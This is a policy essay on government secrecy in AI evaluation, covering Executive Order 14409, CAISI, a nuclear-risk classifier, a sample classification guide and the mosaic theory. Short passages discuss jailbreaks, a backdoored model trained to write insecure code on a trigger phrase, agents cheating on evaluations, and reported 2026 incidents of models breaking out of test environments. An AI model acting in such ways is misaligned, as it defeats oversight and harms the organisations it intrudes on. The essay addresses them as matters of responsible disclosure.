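Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials. Agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

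The order does not explain what would be appropriate. In a letter to the White House later that month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) read it as letting the NSA director decide when to share. But the sentence about the director seems to refer to designating models, so another agency could claim a say in sharing the results. The order also applies only to cyber capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide a test on chemistry or on whether a model deceives its users.

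CAISI was already testing models before the order. In May it had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models in classified environments, sometimes with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. It had also published several assessments of Chinese models.

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected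 to continue testing for the government.

That concern justifies withholding attack details, but not every report. A short pause while agencies agreed on rules would have been reasonable, but by November it had lasted five months. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the findings, while others thought this might bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

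The halt was partial. NIST released the GLM-5.2 findings on July 17, more than a month after the reported instruction, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long. Scale announced DualChem in October, after the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both releases are useful, but they don't replace regular government reports on the leading American models, because the first covered a Chinese model that anyone could download and the second came from a company that sells testing.

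Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the effort to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he pointed out that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests. His request allows for classified tests, so the administration could grant it without changing the order.

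### The unpublished framework

The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their models before release. The White House announced in early August that it had met the deadline. It planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not classify the framework itself or require its publication.

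Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports on leaked parts of the framework, which defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The framework excludes open models. A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cited sources who said companies still did not know how to identify a covered model. The vague definition is a problem even for companies that have read the framework, and those that haven't can't know whether the rules apply to them.

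The White House declined to comment to Axios on its plan to keep the framework secret. Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else, and quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the decision "baffling". More than two dozen organisations from the left and right later asked for the framework's release, Semafor reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The administration has since refused to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

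A Semafor columnist replied to the critics that the government isn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". In his view, private companies know far more about AI safety than the government, and nobody expects an agency to certify a model as safe. The review mainly gives the government an early look at new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

He may be right that the framework contains little, but that is a reason to release it. If it contains no secret tests, publishing it would give nothing away. Legislators would also want to know that the government's review is thin, especially if companies start advertising that their models have passed it. A list from the early look of what a new model can do against foreign networks could be properly classified, but the government could still publish the procedure.

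### Public criteria with classified tests

Under De Mooy's proposal, the government would publish its threshold for reviewing AI models but could keep the tests themselves classified. She bases this on export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. For AI, it would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides. It would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

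The comparison with encryption is imperfect because an engineer chooses a key's length before building anything, while a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but De Mooy would accept it only as a first screen, not as a definition of risk. A public criterion therefore has to describe an ability, as in the water company example. Developers could then write their own tests for that ability and make a reasonable guess at the government's answer. With its secret test items, the government would catch a developer that had trained a model to pass the public version.

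In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) goes further and wants the safety benchmarks themselves to be public and interpretable. Taylor set up CAISI and now runs Axiomatic AI. Public benchmarks would let outsiders check the tests as well as the scores. Publication would suit many safety tests, but models could be trained on any fixed set of published questions, and a realistic cyber test may contain unpatched vulnerabilities.

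The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts classified benchmarks but proposes more independent testers. Under the order, the NSA helps set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. They would report whether a model exceeds the threshold for each standard, does not exceed it or is undetermined, and the NSA director would still decide. The memo estimates the first-year cost at $30 million to $75 million. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models.

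This would probably catch some errors, but a company still couldn't examine the test it was taking. The memo itself warns that companies may stay out of a voluntary scheme if they can't check that the government treats competitors alike. Publishing the criteria and giving each company a written explanation of its result would both help with that.

Others want to move the work out of the intelligence agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership, argued that it belongs where it can be "seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A civilian agency would be more used to publishing, but the White House stopped CAISI's reports even though CAISI is a civilian agency. A law requiring the criteria and decisions to be published would be harder to get round than a change of agency.

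### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, divided the parts another way. They wanted software that could recognise when someone was using Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work on a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's engineers did not know which questions were dangerous, because much of that knowledge is secret. The NNSA knew, but Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations with the agency.

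The NNSA first tested Claude in a Top Secret environment. It then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so engineers without clearances could work with it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, and tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts.

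In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in these preliminary tests, catching 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagging none of the harmless ones. The public learned the purpose, the outline of the method and the score, but not the list or the secret test results.

If the classifier flags none of the 100 harmless prompts in a test, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic found that the classifier flagged some harmless conversations in real use, including discussions of Middle East news. Outsiders also can't tell whether the NNSA's list leaves out an important route to a weapon. Even so, this approach let engineers use secret expertise without learning the secrets, and an AI project could copy it to screen for biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

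### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more about what particular models can do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts it with CAISI, which the administration has been able to sideline. In April 2026 the institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

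A reader of the British report can learn the criterion, the number of attempts and the result, but couldn't rebuild the network or repeat the attack. A foreign intelligence service could learn much the same from it as from an American score on a similar test. An American official who wanted to classify such a score would have to explain what further damage its release could do.

The institute withholds details of its methods so that developers can't game the tests, although it gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results for groups of models without naming each one. In one example, experts needed ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Legislators could see that safeguards were improving without attackers learning which model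 was weaker or how to beat it. But the institute relies on companies' cooperation and chooses which results to release, so readers can't know how bad the unpublished ones are.

The table compares how these arrangements treat each part of an evaluation.

| Arrangement | Criteria | Method | Test items | Results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified | Classified | Classified | Shared "as appropriate" | No duty to publish |
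| De Mooy's proposal | Public | Partly classified | Classified | Yearly figures public, technical findings classified | Public |
| DualChem | Outline public | Outline public | Withheld from developers | Main findings public | Left to the government |
| Nuclear classifier | Controlled, not classified | Outline public | Withheld | Accuracy public | Anthropic announced its use |
| British institute | Mostly public | Partly public | Mostly withheld | Selected results public | The institute does not approve models |

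For most tests, a government AI project could publish the criteria, an outline of the method, the overall score and the decision, and withhold test items still in use and records of successful attacks. If an unreleased model has a serious offensive ability, the project could keep its scores secret until release. The rule of classifying only weights and security measures therefore needs an exception for only the dangerous parts of evaluations.

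### Safety research that could help an attacker

Safety research needs separate treatment because a finding about one model often applies to many others. If researchers discover that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, every developer that uses the method has the same problem. Keeping the finding secret would leave all of their faulty models in use.

Some results help attackers. The clearest example is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. If a jailbreak works on models in public use, the project should treat it like any other security flaw and wait to publish it until the developers have fixed it. The project can announce right away that it has found a jailbreak and how long the search took.

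If someone finds a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, nobody can repair the copies that people already have. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 notes that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. That fact is already public, and policymakers need it when they decide how to treat open models. But a project that finds a new technique that makes this ten times cheaper could reasonably publish the cost and withhold the instructions.

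Researchers also sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave, to see whether their tests catch it. For example, they might teach a model to write secure code except when a certain phrase appears. Other developers need to know which tests missed the behaviour, but they don't need the exact training data or the model, which somebody could misuse.

Developers also need to know how safety tests fail. NIST's page for the renamed centre, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still features a post on how AI agents cheat on evaluations. The post gives attackers almost no help, but a developer that doesn't know about such cheating may trust an inflated score.

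Accidents are the most urgent case. Taylor recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models each broke into other organisations' systems during testing. If the first company to notice had quickly told the others how its agents got out, they could have checked their own test environments. Axios' sources said in September that the American framework set no public standard for reporting such incidents and that the industry had no formal process. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. These reports can include details that would be unsafe to publish, and regulators can warn other developers.

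### Whether compulsory publication would discourage tests

The AI 2040 plan acknowledges that near-total openness could lead companies to avoid tests whose results might embarrass them. Secrecy would remove the embarrassment, but it would also let a manager run a test and ignore the result.

There is little direct evidence of how AI companies would respond to compulsory publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Signing them therefore doesn't show that the companies would have accepted a requirement to publish. OpenAI did urge the government in 2026 to strengthen CAISI, then known for publishing assessments, but most of the prominent ones concerned Chinese competitors.

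Aviation offers a partial model for publishing lessons from AI accidents. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before it shares the lessons. To encourage reporting, the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. The system works partly because there are many pilots. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which one had the accident even without its name.

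A government project can deal with much of the problem by separating required tests from exploratory research. It could publish a list of the tests that every new model must take, then publish each result, waiting if a fault needs to be fixed first. A manager could not skip an embarrassing test without leaving a visible gap in the published results. Researchers exploring a new worry could report in confidence at first, leaving them free to look for bad news. If they found a serious danger, the project would add a test for it to the public list.

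A manager could still choose an easy version of a required test, so people outside her team should write the test items and decide how many attempts the model gets.

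## Writing a security classification guide for an AI project

When officials decide to publish a test's criteria but keep its score secret, they must write the decision down so that staff can follow it. In a classified programme, they record it in the security classification guide, which lists each item's classification level, the reason for secrecy and the date secrecy ends. Obama's executive order on classification covers the whole government in broad categories, so an engineer deciding whether a memo about a failed training run is classified would get little help from it and would turn to the guide.

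For most staff, then, the guide determines which work is secret and which is open. The executive branch had 1,638 original classification authorities in fiscal 2022, according to ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023). The overwhelming majority of classification was derivative and done by everyone else.

### What a guide must contain

eCFR's *Classification* contains the federal rules that implement Obama's order. As of August 2026, they required a guide to name its subject, the official who made the decisions, a contact for questions, and the date it was issued or last reviewed. The guide had to state precisely what needs protection, the level of protection, any special handling instructions and, where useful, what is unclassified. It also had to give a short reason for classification, citing a category in the order, and a date or event for declassification.

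When setting the end date for classification, officials must first look for a date or event less than ten years away at which the information will stop being sensitive. If they can't find one, they ordinarily set ten years, and they may go up to 25 if ten is too short. They can set longer periods from the start for human intelligence sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, but model weights would normally fit neither category.

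The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is stricter, and a project in another agency could adopt some of its rules. It bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret", so an item that can have two levels needs two rows. Three short statements below each classified row explain why the information is valuable, what damage its disclosure would do, and how staff can discuss the subject in unclassified terms.

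The damage statement is probably the manual's most useful addition. Federal rules let an official classify something without writing down the damage, as long as the official can describe it if someone later challenges the decision. An official who has to write it down at the start may realize that they can't identify any damage.

### Wording a row

Arvin Quist, who was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, set out principles for classifying information in *Security Classification of Information* (1993). He recommends that an official first define the item precisely, then apply the legal conditions for classification, and finally state a precise reason for keeping the item secret.

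He gives two examples of bad rows. One makes an aircraft's operating speed classified but doesn't state the speed. The other, which he thinks is worse, covers "significant advances" in a technology without defining a significant advance. An AI project could easily write a row like that about training efficiency. One engineer would apply it to a 5% saving in computing power and another only to a 50% saving. A better row would cover methods that use at least 30% less computing power than the best published method.

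Quist thinks information probably shouldn't be classified if an official can give only a vague reason for keeping it secret. In 1970, the Defense Department listed the lack of a specific rationale as one of three major causes of overclassification. A written reason also helps whoever reviews a row of the guide years later, when the official who wrote it may have left.

Precise rows in a guide can reveal the secret they are meant to protect. Managers like unclassified guides because they are easy to hand out, but Quist found that these are usually too general and that a precise guide to technical work usually has to be classified. An AI project with many uncleared engineers could issue an unclassified guide and put the sensitive figures in a classified annex.

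Outsiders still might not see either document. The Department of Defense manual does not authorise the public release of even unclassified guides, because the items in them could together point to something sensitive. The project could instead publish a separate list of open subjects. Quist cites a similar proposal from 1948, when atomic scientists feared that publishing any finding might break the law. Under that proposal, the Atomic Energy Commission would have published detailed catalogues of the data that were not secret.

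### Drafting the guide

The drafters first need a list of what the project produces, which the people working on it can provide. They also need to search for other guides that cover the same information. The Defense Department keeps an index for this purpose.

They then find out what is already known. The manual calls for a check of what researchers have published at home and abroad, what Americans and foreigners know but haven't published, and how much foreigners know about unpublished American work. Published papers are easy to search, but unpublished knowledge is hard to find in AI because companies hide their best methods. A project might therefore classify a training method as uniquely American when three laboratories already use it. Asking the companies in confidence would help. A company working for the project can also advise on the guide, but the contractor rules in eCFR make classification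 guidance the exclusive responsibility of the government agency that awards the contract.

To describe the harm, drafters can use the manual's questions about lead time. How much sooner would the project have reached its goal if it had known these details at the start? Which details would have saved the most time, and how long can the project realistically protect them? For an algorithm, drafters can express the lead time in months.

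None of the manual's 13 steps is devoted to the benefits of openness, but Quist lists eight criteria for judging them and six for judging the risks. The benefits include faster progress in the programme itself, savings on security, general scientific progress, better public debate and a more credible classification system. An AI project should add the chance that outsiders will find a mistake in its safety work. If the drafters didn't assess these benefits, they would have only the harms to consider and would usually choose secrecy.

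After setting a level and an end date for each classified item, the drafters should be just as careful to list what is unclassified, because a cautious engineer who can't find a subject in the guide may treat it as classified.

The last step is to test the draft guide. The federal rules encourage drafters to consult the guide's users, but a meeting won't reveal every vague row. The project could give eight engineers the draft and 20 old documents, have each engineer mark the documents alone, and rewrite any row on which they disagree. Small error rates compound across rows. If staff apply each row correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will mark a memo involving ten rows entirely correctly only about 60% of the time.

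### A specimen guide

The U.S. Army's *Security Classification Guide Preparation* illustrates the format with a sample guide for an unnamed missile. The table below is a sample guide, dated December 1, 2026, for an imaginary government project that has trained Heron-2, a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls power grids. Where a row gives both an event and a date, classification ends at whichever comes first.

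| Item | Marking | Why | Secrecy ends | What staff can discuss openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights of Heron-2, including compressed copies | Top Secret | A thief could use them within days to attack power grids. | When a downloadable model does as well on the grid test, or December 1, 2031 | That the model exists and what it is for |
| 2. Training code, apart from the code for row 3 | Unclassified | Other laboratories have similar code, so the official can't describe any damage. | – | All of it |
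| 3. The new training schedule, which halves the computing power needed | Secret | A rival could build a similar model before utilities repair the flaws Heron-2 has found. | When somebody else publishes it, or June 1, 2027 | Safety findings about models trained with it |
| 4. Exact computing power used in each training run | Confidential | A rival could use it to estimate how much the schedule in row 3 saves. | When row 3 lapses, or June 1, 2027 | The total to the nearest power of ten |
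| 5. Network maps and guard schedules | Secret | An intruder could use them to plan a theft of the weights. | When the site closes, or December 1, 2036 | The general design of the defences |
| 6. Evaluation criteria | Unclassified | Hostile states already know that power grids are targets. | – | All of them |
| 7. Test items and attack records that reveal an unrepaired flaw | Secret | An attacker could use the flaw against a working grid. | 90 days after the maker issues a repair, or December 1, 2028 | The number of items and the grading method |
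| 8. Heron-2's score on the grid test | Secret | A foreign intelligence service would learn that the model is worth stealing. | When the project releases the model, or December 1, 2027 | That the test took place, and scores on tests of deception |
| 9. Safety case, without facts that other rows make secret | Unclassified | Outside readers may find errors, and the argument alone gives an attacker nothing to use. | – | All of it |
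| 10. Steps in a break-in or a model's escape that somebody could repeat | Secret | Somebody could repeat them before the project repairs the fault. | When the project repairs the fault, or December 1, 2027 | The date, the damage and the progress of repairs |

A real guide would also name the official who signed it and cite a category for every secret row. The scientific and technological category would suit rows 1, 3 and 4, and the category for system vulnerabilities or capabilities would suit the rest. Row 3 reveals how much computing power the schedule saves, so this version of the guide would itself be Secret.

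Most of the rows cover secret information, but only the weights and the site plans could stay secret beyond 2028. If a declassification date proves too early, for example because a manufacturer still hasn't repaired its controllers, an official can extend it before it passes. The official then has to confirm that the information still meets the standards for classification, which is a better safeguard than choosing a 25-year term at the start.

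Some of these choices are debatable. A security officer might want the network maps to be Top Secret, since they could lead a thief to Top Secret weights. The lower level is based on the assumption that an intruder with the maps would still have to defeat the site's other defences. Row 9 is debatable too, because outside reviewers may have to wait up to a year to check any part of the safety argument that depends on the score in row 8. The published version should show where that gap is.

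An unclassified marking does not by itself allow publication. Defense Department guides must explain the separate process for public release. A project that took six months to approve each paper would be much less open than it appears in the table.

### How guides go wrong

The best evidence on bad guides comes from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification* (2022). The auditors chose 50 guides, 43 of them by statistical sampling from a list of 1,501. Officials couldn't find three of the 50 and had failed to cancel four others properly. In the remaining 43, the auditors found these faults, among others:

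- 38 came from officials who had not checked existing guides for conflicts.
- 34 gave no classification level for some of the information.
- 23 gave no reason for some of the secrecy.
- 20 had missed their five-year review.
- 16 had no end date for some items.

An Army guide for small satellites left out the classification level in 35 places. An Air Force guide had blank sections headed "reserved", and nobody could explain why. A guide for American forces in Korea had gone more than 16 years without a review.

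The auditors also found guides that contradicted one another. Two space programmes treated information about their missions as unclassified, while a third made similar information Top Secret. The guides for sensors put algorithms anywhere from unclassified to Secret, and those for cyber systems put test results anywhere from unclassified to Top Secret. Some of these differences may be justified, because one sensor's algorithm can be much more sensitive than another's. But staff who work with two guides need an explanation of the difference, or they will probably choose the higher level to be safe.

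From the sample, the auditors projected that every guide on the list had at least one error, but the errors include minor ones, such as failing to send a copy to the department's index. Missing classification levels are more serious, and they also occur outside the Defense Department. ISOO checked 66 guides from 15 agencies line by line in fiscal 2022 and found that 35% did not fully meet the requirement to give a level for each item and, where useful, to list what is unclassified.

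### What the five-year reviews achieve

Obama's order requires agencies to review all their guides at least every five years. In the first round, agencies reviewed 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012). ISOO's *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* lists a second round in 2017. During the third round, in 2022, the government's total fell from 2,460 guides to 2,116.

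It is hard to tell how much information the reviews freed from classification. Staff can no longer use a cancelled guide to classify anything, so some of the cuts must have mattered. But merging two guides into one may leave all the same information classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results* reported that the Defense Department had dropped more than 400 of about 2,000 guides in the first round, and judged the significance of the changes uncertain.

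The same doubt applies to the third round. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) reports that the department cancelled 283 guides and consolidated or replaced 92, which left 1,810. It reports only four changes to how long information stays classified, three of them extensions. The department also answered yes to every question about whether its guides had the required contents, about five months after its own Inspector General had found guides with missing classification levels, reasons and end dates. Officials may have repaired some guides in the meantime, but agencies shouldn't be the only judges of their own guides.

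### Keeping up with AI

Five years is far too long between reviews of an AI guide. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly 7,800 over five years. Even with a threefold yearly gain, it would fall by a factor of 243. By the first review, a small company might be able to train a model that only a government could afford to train when the official signed the guide.

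The Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center began writing a guide in 2019 and found only one that already dealt thoroughly with AI, from the military AI programme Project Maven. According to the Department of Defense review, the centre decided that a single AI guide for the whole department wasn't feasible, because the technology moved too fast and the projects varied too much. It recommended shared principles, with the details left to each programme's guide. It also pointed out that an AI system's output, or even its existence, may not be as sensitive as the data and algorithms behind it. The reverse is also possible, since a team could train a dangerous model from public data with a published method. The guide therefore needs separate rows for the data, the method and the model.

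The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, has shown that a guide can change quickly. In 2017 it merged all its guidance into one guide and put it in a searchable tool through which any employee can propose a change. Changes take effect as soon as officials approve them, and a new edition comes out about every six months. ISOO has recommended the guide as a model. The agency's subject changes more slowly than AI, but an AI project has fewer people and subjects to cover, so it could probably update its guide at least as fast.

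The guide should be reviewed before its next edition if, for example, a comparable open model is released, somebody else publishes a secret method, or the project's own model shows a new dangerous ability in a test. For urgent changes, the Department of Defense manual lets an official sign an interim memorandum in the same table format and add it to the guide within a year.

The project could also write rows about abilities instead of named models. A row covering the weights of any model that succeeds in at least half of its attacks on the test grid would not need rewriting for Heron-3. But nobody knows whether a new model meets that description until testers have tried it, so the guide would need another row for untested models. That row might classify the weights of any model trained with more computing power than Heron-2 as Top Secret for 60 days. The classification would lapse if the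 tests found nothing dangerous.

Changing the guide often leaves old documents with outdated markings. A memo from March may still be marked Secret under a row that the project dropped in June, and nobody will go back through thousands of memos to correct them. Setting early declassification dates reduces the problem, since each memo also shows the date its secrecy ends.

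## Judging when public pieces add up to a secret

A classification guide lists items one at a time, but readers can combine them. Suppose the imaginary project that trained Heron-2 discloses three unclassified facts over a year. A purchasing notice shows that its data centre has 20,000 chips. An engineer mentions at a conference that the training run lasted 30 days, and a paper reports that each chip averaged 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Anyone who multiplies these figures learns that the run took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If similar models usually need twice as many, a rival also learns that the project has a much better training method.

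Public facts can reveal a secret when combined. Security officials call this compilation, and judges often call it a mosaic. The danger is real, but officials can easily apply the argument too broadly, since almost any fact might matter to somebody who already knows enough other facts.

### The compilation rule

Obama's classification order defines a compilation as a collection of existing unclassified items. Officials may classify a compilation if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

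In the Heron-2 example, the relationship is the total computing power. The first condition holds because the specimen guide already classifies the exact total as Confidential. The second holds because none of the three facts gives the total by itself.

The Department of Defense manual on classification guides is stricter about how officials use the rule. They should avoid classifying data just because a lot of it is in one place, unless they can explain the damage that disclosure could cause. An original classification authority has to make the decision and write it into the guide, so an engineer worried about a folder of unclassified memos can't classify it herself. Under the manual, items already classified at one level may also need a higher level when combined.

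Staff who use AI assistants will probably run into this problem more often. An assistant's summary of 500 unclassified memos may include a connection that no single memo contains. Unless the guide covers that connection, the engineer who asked for the summary won't know how to mark it.

### The mosaic in court

Victor Marchetti resigned from the CIA in 1969 after nearly 14 years. He had signed a promise not to reveal classified information without written permission, and when he began writing about the agency, the government went to court to enforce that promise. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit upheld the restriction for classified information that officials had not already made public. The judges reasoned that a fact may look trivial to an outsider but matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene". They also thought courts knew too little about intelligence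 to review classification decisions well.

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit made the mosaic comparison explicit. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the NSA's interception of their international messages. The government refused to confirm whether it had intercepted them, and the court accepted that refusal. It compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces, and held that judges owe claims of military secrecy the "utmost deference". It applied the same reasoning to a programme that was already partly public.

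The judges in *Halkin* warned that if a foreign organisation had communicated with several of the plaintiffs, a list of whose messages the NSA had and hadn't collected could reveal which circuits the agency was monitoring.

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a Freedom of Information Act request for the names of researchers and universities involved in MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War research on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold researchers' names as intelligence sources, and universities' names because a knowledgeable reader could use them to identify the researchers. The decision relied on a law protecting intelligence sources, not on the compilation rule, but it again involved a specific inference.

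Courts have also used the idea against the government. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *United States v. Maynard* that police who tracked a car for weeks learned far more than any single trip would have shown. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* calls this the first big decision to apply a mosaic theory to the constitutional limits on searches.

David Pozen, then a law student, wrote the first detailed study of the mosaic theory for the *Yale Law Journal* (2005). He considered it essentially valid, but found that agencies had asserted it more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and sometimes in ways that nobody could disprove. An agency could withhold almost any document by saying that it looks harmless only to someone without the other pieces, and that naming those pieces would complete the mosaic.

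Jaffer (2010) argues in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes that facts can become more significant in combination, but that people usually bring up the theory to win an argument about secrecy. The general possibility is not evidence that the facts in a given case combine in this way.

Pozen wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely. An agency can explain an inference to a judge without publishing it, as the NSA did in *Halkin*, where its deputy director testified in private. The plaintiffs' lawyers couldn't attend, so no one with a reason to doubt his testimony could question him. If an agency won't explain the inference even to a judge or a cleared reviewer inside the government, it probably hasn't worked out what the inference is.

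### Designing a bomb from public sources

The government once tested a mosaic claim by experiment. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to try to design an atomic bomb, to find out whether a country with no access to secrets could do it. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had designed weapons before. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials were worried about which country would get the bomb next.

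The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, using only published literature and unclassified computing help. The laboratory gave them clearances anyway, since any design they produced would be Restricted Data. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, this rule was meant to keep committee members from revealing, by a raised eyebrow for example, that the physicists were on the right track.

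The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. The team thought a simpler uranium bomb would have been quicker, but they chose a plutonium implosion design because it was more efficient and a more interesting problem. Their plans were detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device, and in April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test". After the final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile but could have been carried by truck.

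The experiment is good evidence that capable people can work out a major secret from public sources, but weaker evidence that anyone could. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not.

They also never built the bomb. They estimated in their report that making the plutonium would require a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. Frank argued that a few pages can't pass on the practical skill that weapons work requires. A complete AI training recipe would be easier to use, at least for a company that already trains large models.

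Officials also can't learn from the experiment what to withhold. Livermore had no second team working from a smaller library, so nobody knows whether removing one book or a hundred would have stopped the first team.

Government reviewers removed the bibliography from the public copy of Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967). Every source listed was unclassified, but a bomb designer could use the list to decide which ones to read. The reviewers relied on the Atomic Energy Act, but the example fits the idea behind the compilation rule well, because the list connects those sources to a design that experts judged would work, which no single source does.

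### Whether published AI papers could add up to a recipe

Papers on model design, training data and training methods might each be harmless, but a hostile state could combine them to learn how to build a dangerous model. The compilation rule doesn't cover most of these papers because Obama's order applies only to government information. That excludes papers that universities and companies write for themselves, and any reading list that a private researcher compiles from them. Morland's hydrogen bomb article was also a private compilation, so the government had to use the Atomic Energy Act against it.

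Recalling the papers would be hopeless anyway, because thousands of people have copies. Under the order, an agency may reclassify information it has declassified and released only if, among other things, it can reasonably recover the information without attracting undue attention. That provision doesn't cover papers that were never classified, but recovering them would pose the same problem.

When government scientists write a survey of public papers, the government owns the survey. An official could classify it if it revealed a new and dangerous relationship, but most surveys wouldn't reveal one. Suppose three published methods each make training twice as efficient. Any reader can multiply the gains and hope for an eightfold improvement. The real gain might be only threefold if the methods partly duplicate one another, or twentyfold if they reinforce one another. The real figure would be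 new and valuable, but finding it takes an experiment. If the government ran that experiment, an official could classify the result without having to argue that public pieces add up to a secret.

Some papers describe a whole training method, as DeepSeek's paper on R1 did. A government summary of such a paper fails the rule's second condition because the paper has already revealed the relationship.

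A vaguer rule, such as a ban on releasing anything that might contribute to a dangerous recipe, would have no limit. A set of 100 papers contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. An official who spent one minute on each triple would need 2,695 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

The official would also end up withholding nearly everything. Each paper belongs to 4,851 of the triples. If only one triple in 1,000 looked suspicious, and the suspicious ones were scattered at random, more than 99% of the papers would belong to at least one. The official therefore has to start from a specific relationship and look for papers that reveal it, rather than from the papers.

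### AI agents that combine public information

Scattered facts used to have some protection because collecting them took a lot of work. Language models that can search the web have greatly reduced that work, at least for facts about people.

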